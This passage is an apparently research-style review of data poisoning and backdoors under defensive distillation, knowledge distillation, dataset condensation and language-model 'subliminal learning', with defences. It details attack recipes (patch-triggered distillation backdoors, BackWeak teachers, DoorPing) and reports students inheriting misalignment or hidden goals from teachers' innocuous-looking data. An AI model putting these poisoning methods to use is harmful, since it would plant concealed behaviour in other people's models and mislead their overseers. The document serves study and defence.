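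At deployment, the network no longer divides its logits by T, so they remain large. With logits of 800, 200 and 0, the second class gets a probability of around 10⁻²⁶⁰. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and the gradient both round to zero. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, even if the decision boundary is close.

Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With that and two other small changes, the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images at T = 100, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, but Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled networks, so the difference does not mean that distillation made networks more vulnerable.

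They followed this with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which introduced three stronger attacks, each designed to minimise a different measure of the change to the image. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger. On MNIST, the attack that alters as few pixels as possible needed 19 on average instead of 16. The biggest relative increase was on CIFAR-10, where the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Training temperature made no visible difference. Between 1 and 100, its correlation with the distance to the nearest successful attack was −0.05.

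The second paper also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner altered images until an ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence, then gave them to the distilled network, which also misclassified nearly all of them. For text classifiers, *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports attack success rates of 96% to 98%, again with no visible difference between temperatures. An attacker can also exploit the masking. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), a participant in shared training submits a defensively distilled model that looks robust in standard tests but isn't.

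Carlini and Wagner altered only the inputs to networks trained on clean data, so their results bear on poisoning only indirectly. If temperature has no effect on the distance to the boundary, and attacks on an ordinary network also work on a distilled one, then distillation probably leaves the boundary roughly where ordinary training puts it. Distillation would presumably not correct a boundary that poisoned data had moved.

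### A poisoned image in both stages

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit" to the training set. The teacher trains on the labels as given, so the first stage offers no more protection than any other network has. If the teacher fits the poison, it might give one of these pictures a logit of 8 for "speed limit", 2 for "stop" and 0 for "yield".

| Softmax temperature | Speed limit | Stop | Yield |
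|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The attacker's class still comes first in the second row's soft label, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order. The probabilities are close together, but this does not mean that the procedure has largely neutralised the poison. To reproduce 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28 at temperature 20, the student needs logits of 8, 2 and 0, or the same three numbers shifted by a constant. When the defender sets the temperature to 1, the student gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.997, the same as the teacher would.

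Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that an ideal student would, in theory, converge to its teacher, and they attributed the benefit they saw from defensive distillation to real training falling short of that ideal. There is therefore little reason to expect distillation to protect against a poisoned teacher, since a student that learns better also copies the effects of the poisoning more closely.

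The example may also overstate how soft the label is, because it holds the logits fixed. A teacher trained at temperature 20 can make its logits about 20 times larger, for the reason Carlini and Wagner gave, so its soft label for a poison it has fitted could still be close to 0.997 at that temperature. Papernot and colleagues, however, reported much softer outputs for their CIFAR-10 network, with an average top probability of 0.14 at temperature 20. The order of the classes is the same whether the label is soft or sharp.

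One of their theoretical arguments is weaker evidence of protection against poisoning than it sounds. They argued that if two training sets differ in a single example, the resulting soft labels are statistically close at a suitable temperature, and that this stability should help the student generalise. But at a high temperature nearly all soft labels are close to one another, so a poison can reverse the answer while barely changing the soft label. For example, at T = 100, logits of (8, 2, 0) give the first two classes probabilities of 0.35 and 0.33, while logits of (2, 8, 0) give them 0.33 and 0.35. At T = 1, the first set of logits gives the first class a probability of 0.997, and the second set gives the second class the same probability.

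Defensive distillation trains the teacher and the student on the same images, so a backdoor's trigger appears in both stages. If the attacker's stop signs carry a sticker, the student is trained on those images too, with soft labels that still rank "speed limit" highest. Distillation on clean images can greatly weaken a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes distilling a backdoored image model on a clean quarter of its dataset, ImageNet-100. The number of images with the trigger that the model wrongly assigned to the attacker's class fell from 1,683 to 38. Defensive distillation as published does not include a clean set like this.

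The effect on clean-label poison is harder to determine. In a feature-collision attack aimed at a fish, the teacher might give the poisoned dog picture a soft label of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "fish". Training on this label should shift the student's boundary less than training on the hard label "dog". Gradient matching could also become less effective, because the attacker aligned the gradients using the original labels. However, poison that has already moved the teacher's boundary also affects the soft labels of nearby clean images. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

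In 2017 the defence's inventors conceded that attackers could evade it and proposed a revised version. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. The student's new label for each training image is

- 1 − αu for the class given in the dataset,
- αu for the outlier class,
- 0 for every other class,

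where u is the first network's uncertainty about the image, scaled so that its largest value is 1, and α is 0.9 in the main experiments. This version trusts the dataset's labels more than the original did. For a stop sign labelled "speed limit", the new label gives "stop" a probability of zero even if the first network correctly recognised the sign. The outlier class might blunt a poison that left the first network very uncertain, since up to 0.9 of the label would go there. A poison that the network had fitted confidently would keep nearly all the weight on the attacker's class.

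### When the teacher has not fitted the poison

In the original procedure, the teacher's output can correct a wrong label. If the teacher gives the mislabelled stop sign logits of 2 for "speed limit" and 8 for "stop", the soft label ranks "stop" first and the student trains on the correct class. Even when the teacher misclassifies the image, the student can sometimes classify it correctly, as long as the teacher's confidence is low.

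Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, worked out when a student correctly classifies mislabelled examples that its teacher gets wrong. They studied a simplified setting with two classes, where a share p of the labels in each is flipped at random. Both models are linear classifiers on fixed features with a penalty on large weights, and the student trains only on the teacher's soft labels, at temperature 1. When p is low, the teacher classifies everything correctly. In a middle range, the teacher gets the mislabelled examples wrong and the student gets them right. Above that range, both get them wrong. For one choice of penalty, they proved that the middle range includes every p from 37.5% to 46.1%.

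The student can do better because soft labels pool information from similar examples. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) derives a formula for the student's outputs with any number of classes and shows that distillation amounts to averaging labels among examples with similar features.

For example, suppose that three of ten similar pictures of stop signs are mislabelled "speed limit", and that each round of training replaces every picture's label with an equal mixture of its old label and the group's average, which is 0.7 for "stop". After the first round, the teacher gives the three mislabelled pictures a probability of 0.35 for "stop" and still misclassifies them. After the second, the student gives them 0.175 + 0.35 = 0.525 and classifies them correctly. For the seven other pictures, the probability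 of "stop" falls from 1 to 0.85 and then to 0.775. Das and Sanghavi found the same trade-off, in which the student gains accuracy but loses confidence on the correctly labelled examples.

Averaging corrects errors that are scattered among correct examples, but a competent attacker has no reason to scatter them. If ten stop signs carry the same sticker and the same wrong label, and the network comes to rely on the sticker, their closest neighbours in feature space are each other. The group's average for "stop" is then 0, and repeating the procedure does not change it. Averaging also does not help against clean-label poison, which contains no wrong labels.

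The experiments in this line of work also differ from poisoning attacks. Das and Sanghavi tested students with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, whereas the attacks described earlier often need 1% or less. They call one kind of corruption "adversarial", but it replaces labels at random with one of the five classes that a clean teacher most readily confuses with the true one, without optimising the errors towards a goal. They also trained only the last layer of each network. A deep network that trains all its layers can often memorise a wrong label completely, which leaves little uncertainty in its soft label to pass on to the student.

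High temperature does not seem to produce the dilution either. Jeong and Chung show that in their linear setting, after a suitable rescaling of the loss, training at any temperature gives the same solution as training at temperature 1. They also study a change to the soft labels that, unlike temperature, alters the ranking of the classes by keeping only the teacher's two most likely classes and giving each a probability of one half. Applied to the poisoned stop sign, this turns 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which removes the attacker's lead and lets similar images break the tie. When many labels were wrong, one round of distillation with these labels worked better than several rounds of ordinary distillation. The method might help against scattered label flips, but Jeong and Chung studied noise rather than deliberate poisoning, and a cluster of matching poisons would break the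 tie in the attacker's favour.

### Evidence from poisoned networks

There are very few direct measurements of defensively distilled networks trained on poisoned data. *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm* (Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro, 2023) addresses the subject most explicitly. It states that the teacher is not immune to poisoning and that an attacker could place harmful points near the decision boundary, but it does not measure how much damage those points do.

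Badjie and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on clean and altered pictures of German traffic signs to filter images before they reach the teacher. This network learns to remove disturbances from an image as it compresses and reconstructs it. The system discards any image whose reconstruction error exceeds 0.003 and passes the reconstructions of the rest to the teacher, which trains at temperature 5.

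Badjie and colleagues poisoned the training set with images altered by the fast gradient sign method and by a ten-step version of it, both with a perturbation size of 0.01. The teacher reached 99.89% accuracy in training. The student correctly classified 76.09% of the adversarial images in the test set, and the team concluded that it had overcome defensive distillation's weakness to poisoning.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. The 76.09% measures resistance to evasion, because the altered images were test inputs. The paper does not give the share of the training set that was poisoned or the result for a distilled network trained on the same data without the filter, so readers cannot tell how much harm the poison did or how much the filter prevented. The poison may have done very little harm. The paper describes changes to the pixels but none to the labels, and training on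 such images with correct labels resembles a simple form of adversarial training, which could have made the network more robust.

The filter's performance is also unclear. The average reconstruction error on the evaluation data was 0.0082, nearly three times the threshold, and Badjie and colleagues did not report how many clean images the filter discarded or how many altered ones it let through. They also did not test targeted poisoning, backdoors or an attacker who knew about the autoencoder and could choose perturbations that it reconstructs well. Flipping labels would be even easier, since a filter that checks only pixels cannot detect the change.

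A more informative experiment would train the same architecture on the same poisoned data with and without defensive distillation, at several temperatures, and report the attack success rate for both teacher and student. No published study seems to do this, although the networks in the original paper had only nine layers and would take little compute to train today. The closest substitute is research on ordinary distillation, in which several groups have measured how much of a teacher's backdoor transfers to the student, including at different temperatures.

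## Poisoned data and poisoned teachers in image-model distillation

In defensive distillation, one defender trains both networks on the same images. In ordinary distillation, someone else has often trained the teacher, and the student learns from it on different images. An attacker may therefore be able to poison only the teacher or only the student's images. In both cases, whether the student acquires a backdoor depends mainly on the teacher's outputs for the images used in distillation.

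### Wrong labels and a clean teacher

The student usually learns from the dataset's labels and the teacher's probabilities together. Its loss on an image with label y is

L = (1 − λ) CE(y, p_S) + λ T² KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives y a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities p_S match the teacher's p_T, and grows as they move apart. T is the softmax temperature in the second term, and the factor T² keeps that term's gradients at a similar size when T changes. The student learns only from the labels at λ = 0 and only from the teacher at λ = 1, the value used in the original form of defensive distillation.

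Suppose the student's data includes a stop sign with the attacker's sticker and the label "speed limit". The teacher is clean and unaffected by the sticker, so it gives "stop" a probability of 0.95, "speed limit" 0.04 and "yield" 0.01. At T = 1, minimising L is equivalent to training on the blended label (1 − λ)y + λp_T. At λ = 0.2, the blend gives "speed limit" 0.81 and "stop" 0.19. At λ = 0.8, "speed limit" falls to 0.23 and "stop" rises to 0.76. "Stop" has the larger share once λ exceeds about 0.52.

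Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, measured this effect with an ordinary backdoor, made by adding a white patch to training images and changing their labels. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the backdoor's success rate fell from above 80% to near zero on CIFAR-100, and from close to 100% to near zero on CIFAR-10. A clean teacher can therefore suppress a backdoor that relies on wrong labels if the student gives the teacher enough weight.

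### Images that a clean teacher misclassifies

The teacher's correct answers are what defeat the ordinary backdoor, so Ma and colleagues designed an attack around images that the teacher gets wrong. It has five steps:

1. Choose a source class, such as deer, and a target class, such as frog.
2. Run an evasion attack on the teacher, changing the pixels of each deer image slightly until the teacher classifies it as a frog.
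3. Add a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner.
4. Query the teacher again, and return to step 2 if it no longer classifies the patched image as a frog.
5. Add the images to the student's training data with the label "frog".

Both terms of the loss now push the student towards "frog". The patch is the same in every image, while the pixel changes from step 2 vary, so the student is more likely to learn to respond to the patch. At test time the attacker adds only the patch to an ordinary picture of a deer. The teacher should still recognise the deer, because nobody has altered the teacher.

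Projected gradient descent (PGD), an evasion method that takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit, works well for step 2. With PGD on CIFAR-10, the student classified 99% of patched deer as frogs at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, compared with 3% to 4% for a student distilled on clean data. The poisoned student's accuracy on clean images was around 80%, no lower than the clean student's, although ordinary training brings the same architecture to well over 90%.

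Six of the eleven evasion methods tested, including PGD, had success rates above 90% at both values of λ. The fast gradient sign method reached only 68% at λ = 0.5 and 24% at λ = 1, and Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 13% and 6%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the less successful methods produce a less stable teacher signal, or that the student learns the pixel changes instead of the patch. The attack therefore needs images that the teacher misclassifies with confidence.

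Because the student ignores the labels at λ = 1, an attacker who succeeds at this setting could contribute unlabelled images and rely on the teacher to mislabel them. The attack would be well suited for use against systems that collect unlabelled pictures from the web and label them with a trusted model, where there are no submitted labels for a person to check.

The success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 75% with 10% of the deer images poisoned and above 95% with all of them poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of deer, so 10% is 500 images, or 1% of the whole training set. The 99% results come from the main runs, which added poisoned copies of the entire source class to the clean data, so roughly one training image in eleven was poisoned. The experiment that varied the rate replaced deer images instead of adding to them. At 100%, its student had no ordinary deer images to learn from,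 so the top of that range is less informative.

The attacker also needs access to the teacher, because step 4 requires its predictions and PGD requires its gradients. A substitute model might work, since images that Carlini and Wagner made to fool one network often fooled another, but the published procedure checks every image against the real teacher. A company that distils from a public model gives attackers this access.

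The experiments on larger images are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes, with chihuahua as the source and Egyptian cat as the target, and used an image generator to produce images intermediate between the two. They report success rates of 94% at λ = 0.5 and 90% at λ = 1. However, as the paper describes the data, every training image labelled "Egyptian cat" carried the patch, so the student was trained on an unusually strong correlation between the patch and the label. In another experiment in the same paper, the patch succeeded on at most 19% of clean chihuahua images, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

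### Poisoned teachers and the choice of images

A teacher's backdoor usually doesn't reach the student when the distillation images are clean. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor in 10% of its training images. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With a small grid in the corner as the trigger, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the teacher and 4.3% on the student. The highest success rate on any student was 17.8%.

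This result follows from the loss, which compares the two networks only on the images in the distillation set. None of these images contained a trigger, so the student could match the teacher on all of them without learning how the teacher responds to the grid.

People often distil without access to the original data, for example because the images are private medical scans. Hong and colleagues tested three methods for doing this. With each method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors reached the student with a success rate above 90%. One method trains a generator to produce images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible, then trains the student on those images. A trigger causes such disagreement because the teacher responds to it and the student does not yet. The generator can therefore produce something like the trigger, which the student then learns. With this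 method, the grid backdoor's success rate in the student was 96.9%.

Another method uses crops from a single large photograph unrelated to CIFAR-10. Neither the attacker nor the teacher helps make these images, but the grid backdoor still reached the student with a 99.6% success rate. Images can therefore be unsafe even if nobody deliberately placed a trigger in them. Random patterns in unfamiliar pictures may resemble a trigger closely enough to affect the teacher's probabilities, which the student learns from.

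Some backdoors did not transfer even under these conditions. With the generator, the success rate was 0% for a wave pattern spread across the whole image and 0.3% for one type of invisible trigger. Transfer also depended on the teacher's architecture, with the grid backdoor's success rate dropping from 96.9% to 4.6% when the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16.

### Backdoors that affect the teacher's clean outputs

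Clean images from the right distribution protect the student only if the backdoor does not affect the teacher's outputs for those images. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) builds teachers whose backdoors do affect these outputs. The attacker publishes a teacher online without knowing who will download it, what student they will train or which images they will use.

The attacker first trains a clean teacher, then computes a faint trigger that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Clean models assign images with this trigger to the target class only about 5% of the time. The attacker then adds the trigger to 30% of their training images, labels those images with the target class, and fine-tunes the teacher at one hundredth of the original learning rate, keeping the last layer fixed.

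On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.97% in the teacher and 97.5% in a student distilled on separate, clean images. The student's clean accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 90.3% for a student of a clean teacher. On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the success rate in three different students ranged from 70% to 81%.

The low learning rate is essential, because when the teacher was fine-tuned at the original learning rate, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in the teacher but only 3.6% in the student. Wang and Zhao suppose that large steps produce a sharp, local distortion around the trigger and barely change the outputs for clean images. Small steps would spread the association through the network's features, which would also slightly change the probabilities for clean images. The students' results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

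Transfer also depends on how the victim distils. The table gives the success rate in CIFAR-10 students as the victim changes one setting at a time.

| Weight λ (T = 5) | Success rate | Temperature T (λ = 0.5) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1 | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.1% | 3 | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 5 | 97.4% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 9 | 97.1% |

A higher λ makes this backdoor more effective, but it suppressed the ordinary backdoor when the teacher was clean. If only the labels or only the teacher is poisoned, the clean source counteracts the poisoned one. A defender who doesn't know which is poisoned therefore cannot choose a safe value of λ.

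Temperature matters because the backdoor only slightly changes the outputs on clean images. Suppose fine-tuning raises the target class's logit on a clean picture of a truck from 2 to 4, while the logits for "truck" and a third class stay at 10 and 0. At T = 1, the target's probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.0025, which hardly affects the student's loss. At T = 5, it rises from 0.15 to 0.21. Defensive distillation combines λ = 1 with temperatures such as 20. Wang and Zhao did not test that combination, but their results give no reason to expect a high temperature to block a backdoor.

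The BackWeak attacker trains the teacher and chooses its learning rate, which gives them more control than an attacker who can only poison data. When Hong and colleagues poisoned 10% of their teachers' training images, the backdoor transferred much less to students trained on clean images.

Wang and Zhao also question whether some earlier attacks on distillation planted backdoors at all. They re-implemented one called ADBA and found that its trigger made a clean teacher predict the target class on 94% of CIFAR-10 images. Such a trigger is an evasion attack that works on most inputs, so its success in the student does not show that a backdoor passed through distillation. When they adjusted ADBA until its trigger had no effect on clean models, its success rate in the student fell to 6.7%. A simplified version of another attack, SCAR, also worked only with triggers that could already fool a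 clean model, though this is weaker evidence against the original SCAR. A high attack success rate in a student is therefore little evidence of a transferred backdoor unless the same trigger's success rate on a clean model is also known.

### Backdoors in condensed datasets

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, is a different technique that compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images meant to train a model almost as well as the original data. An early method reduced the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to 100, and a network trained on those reached 65% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full set. The victim here receives poisoned data rather than a poisoned teacher, and the attacker may be whoever made the condensed set.

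In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried adding a trigger to one of the 100 finished images, which gave a success rate of only 15%. Adding visible triggers to more images would be risky because a buyer can look through all 100 in a few minutes.

They then moved the attack to an earlier stage, before or during condensation. Their simpler version, NaiveAttack, adds a white 2 × 2 pixel square to 1% of the original images, changes those images' labels and runs condensation as usual. Its success rate reached about 70% in some settings, but condensation often discarded this trigger along with other minor details. On CIFAR-100, its highest success rate was 13%.

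The stronger version, DoorPing, changes the trigger during condensation, which alternates between training a model on the synthetic images and adjusting those images. In each round, DoorPing selects the unit in the model's last hidden layer with the largest total weight and alters the trigger's pixels to magnify that unit's output. It then adds the new trigger to 1% of the original images before the synthetic images are next adjusted. The trigger therefore stays tied to features the current model relies on.

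DoorPing's success rate was above 95% in all but two of the 16 main combinations of dataset, architecture and condensation method, and the lowest was 69%. In one typical case, clean accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.5%. The trigger was not visible in the synthetic images, which look abstract even without an attack. In these tests, the victim trained the same architecture that the attacker had used for condensation. When the architectures differed, the attack worked well with images condensed by gradient matching on a small convolutional network, but mostly worked poorly with images made by the older method, which fits the data more closely to one model.

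An attacker can poison a condensed dataset without running the condensation. In *Dark Distillation*, Yang and Zhang (2025) consider an attacker who intercepts a clean condensed set, alters it and passes it on, without access to the original images. The attacker trains a model on the condensed set, then adjusts random noise until the model confidently assigns it to a given class. The attacker makes five such images per class to replace the missing originals, adds a trigger to them, and uses them to adjust the condensed set so that a model trained on it associates the trigger with the target class. A second term in the loss preserves accuracy by keeping the training gradients close to those of the clean set.

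With ten images per class for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when attacker and victim used the same architecture. It was much less reliable with other architectures. The success rate was 88% for one ResNet-18 set-up and averaged 41% for AlexNet, with an equally large standard deviation. The attack also reduced accuracy, from 42.6% to 35.9% with one condensation method and from 51.7% to 37.8% with another. Yang and Zhang describe these losses as acceptable, but a victim who knew what accuracy to expect from the clean set would probably notice a 14-point drop.

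Later work looks at what makes these backdoors survive and how to hide them. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that Chung and colleagues found larger triggers generalise better from the condensed data, which may help explain why a four-pixel square often disappeared. *SNEAKDOOR* (2026) and *InkDrop* (2026) both assume a malicious provider who takes no part in the victim's training, and try to make the poisoned images hard to distinguish from clean condensed ones. *SNEAKDOOR* describes a trade-off between concealment, the attack's success rate and accuracy on clean data.

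### Distillation as a way to remove backdoors

Distillation can remove a backdoor from a poisoned model only if the distillation images contain neither the trigger nor anything the teacher treats as one, and the teacher's outputs for those images carry no trace of the backdoor. If the student starts from poisoned weights instead of random ones, training must also overwrite what the student has already learned. Where these conditions fail, the student can inherit the backdoor while matching its teacher perfectly.

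A new student trained on clean images, such as the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that Hong and colleagues used, can satisfy all of them but may be much less accurate than its teacher. Their student of the grid-backdoored teacher was 74.6% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the teacher. The student was smaller and trained on a fifth as many images.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the poisoned network and repairs it, which preserves more of its accuracy. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small clean set and uses this copy as the teacher. The original poisoned network, as the student, then trains on the same clean images with an extra loss term that makes it respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

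To measure where a network responds, the method takes a layer's activations F_c, one grid of numbers for each channel c, and adds up their squares at every position:

A = Σ_c F_c².

The extra loss for that layer is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's after scaling both to length 1,

‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖,

and a factor β sets its weight against the ordinary cross-entropy. In a backdoored network, the map for a triggered image concentrates on the trigger. Fine-tuning weakens this response in the teacher, and matching the maps weakens it further in the student. The sum includes every channel, so the loss can also change units that clean images barely activate.

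With 5% of the clean training data, the method reduced the average success rate of six backdoor attacks from 99.0% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone reduced the average success rate to 37.4%. One attack that optimises its trigger still succeeded 19.6% of the time after the repair. With 1% of the clean data, the average success rate was still 35.9%, and with 20% it was close to zero.

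The choice of teacher also mattered. When Li and colleagues used the unrepaired network as the teacher and the fine-tuned copy as the student, the attacks' success rate fell only slightly. A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data also removed most of the backdoor, but it was a poor classifier and lowered the student's accuracy considerably. When training ran too long, the student copied what remained of the backdoor in the fine-tuned teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping after a few passes through the data. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) applied distillation to networks that turn images into features for other models. It also gave the defender a small set of clean data and found that a fine-tuned teacher worked best.

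This repair also works against BackWeak. Wang and Zhao applied it to a poisoned ResNet-34 teacher before distillation, which cut the attack's success rate from 99.97% to 5.8% in the teacher and from 97.5% to 3.3% in its student. But accuracy also fell, from 88.0% to 70.7% in the teacher and from 89.8% to 85.7% in the student. They argue that the slight changes to clean outputs that let the backdoor pass through distillation also make it easy to erase.

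A defender without any clean data has weaker options. Hong and colleagues propose a defence that randomly shuffles channels in the teacher's last layers. Shuffling changes most ordinary predictions, but predictions caused by a trigger often stay the same because the trigger depends on only a few channels. The defence gives less weight to synthetic images whose predictions stay the same, or steers the generator away from them. If necessary, it then searches for a single perturbation that changes the student's output on most images and trains the student to ignore it. The defence reduced the grid backdoor's success rate from 96.9% to 0.7%, but two other backdoors still succeeded 22.5% and 33.3% of the time.

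Clean data can also fail to remove a backdoor if the trigger occurs in ordinary images. *INK* (2023) uses natural image features as its trigger. The poisoned teacher therefore mislabels some of the student's clean images, which in effect poisons the student's data, and the attack's success rate in the student was similar to the teacher's or higher. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches a training set for patterns that many images already share, then changes only the labels of images with the chosen pattern. At test time, the attacker makes a local change that gives the target image the same pattern. Unlike the BackWeak attacker, this attacker does not need to control the teacher's training. The success rate stayed above 96% after distillation on clean data, because the pattern already occurred in the clean images.

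## Language models trained on the outputs of other models

Developers distil language models using prompts instead of images, and they also choose whether the student copies the teacher's text or the token probabilities used to generate it. Harmless-looking text can pass on some of the teacher's traits, and the probabilities can pass on backdoors that the text does not.

### Text and token probabilities

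A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then usually samples the next token from those probabilities. In sequence distillation, the developer collects the teacher's answers to a set of prompts and fine-tunes the student on that text. In logit distillation, the developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position, with the same kind of loss as for an image student. Anyone with an account can collect text from a commercial model, but logit distillation usually requires a teacher whose weights are public, since it uses the full probabilities.

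Suppose a backdoor has raised the probability that a teacher begins its answer to a harmless question with "Sorry" from 0.01% to 1%. If the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, every such prompt includes this change in its training signal. If the student is trained on the teacher's text, only about one in a hundred of these answers begins with "Sorry", or none if the developer always takes the most likely token. With random sampling, tokens appear in proportion to their probabilities, so over enough text both methods push the student the same way on average, even though no single answer reveals the shift.

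### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that text can transmit a trait that has nothing to do with its content. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, stating that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the required format.
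4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the version published in *Nature*. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named it 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

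Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. One teacher was broadly misaligned, meaning it often gave harmful answers. Its student also became misaligned, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who had complained about her husband. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning on maths problems, even when the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

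Poor filtering does not seem to explain these results. Cloud and colleagues looked for the traits with language-model classifiers, by showing a model many examples at once, and by reading the data themselves, but none of these methods worked reliably. The trait also did not pass between unrelated models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls that any model could read, they would probably have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both started from the same earlier model. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

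Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. A simplified case with squared error shows the idea. Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student both start from, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait, with Δ small. On any input, the outputs of the two networks differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

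Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ, and the overlap can have either sign.

The theorem covers only one small training step, and it does not give the size of the movement or guarantee that a particular trait will appear in the student's answers. Cloud and colleagues showed that the effect can build up over a whole training run. They trained a small network to match teacher outputs that did not stand for any digit, using images that were not handwritten digits, and the network still learned to classify MNIST digits.

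Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science how an attacker could use its finding to poison other people's models. The attacker would give a model a hidden goal, use it to generate fine-tuning data that other people find useful, and publish the data. Anyone who then fine-tunes the same base model on the data may also give their model the hidden goal. Hollinsworth thought the largest AI companies were more likely to do this to their own models by accident than to be attacked this way.

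### Where the effect fails

Several groups tried to reproduce subliminal learning in open-weight models in 2026, with uneven results. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found it weaker in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, the Qwen student named the animal less often than the control did. Traits transferred less well through lists of chess moves than through numbers.

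The researchers expected single digits to leave less room for a hidden signal than three-digit numbers, but single digits made the transfer stronger. They also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait-bearing teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a defender could not rely on such a test.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a product of two thin matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the update can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026),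 in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, added that transfer needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales each parameter's updates separately, and failed with plain gradient descent.

Both limits depend on the training set-up. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose a separate learning rate for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 distinct lists, the effect was strong at every rank they tested and in full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent also worked with enough varied data. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) had already shown in *Subliminal Steering* that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser was necessary when the researcher instilled the trait by altering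 the teacher's internal activations instead of prompting it.
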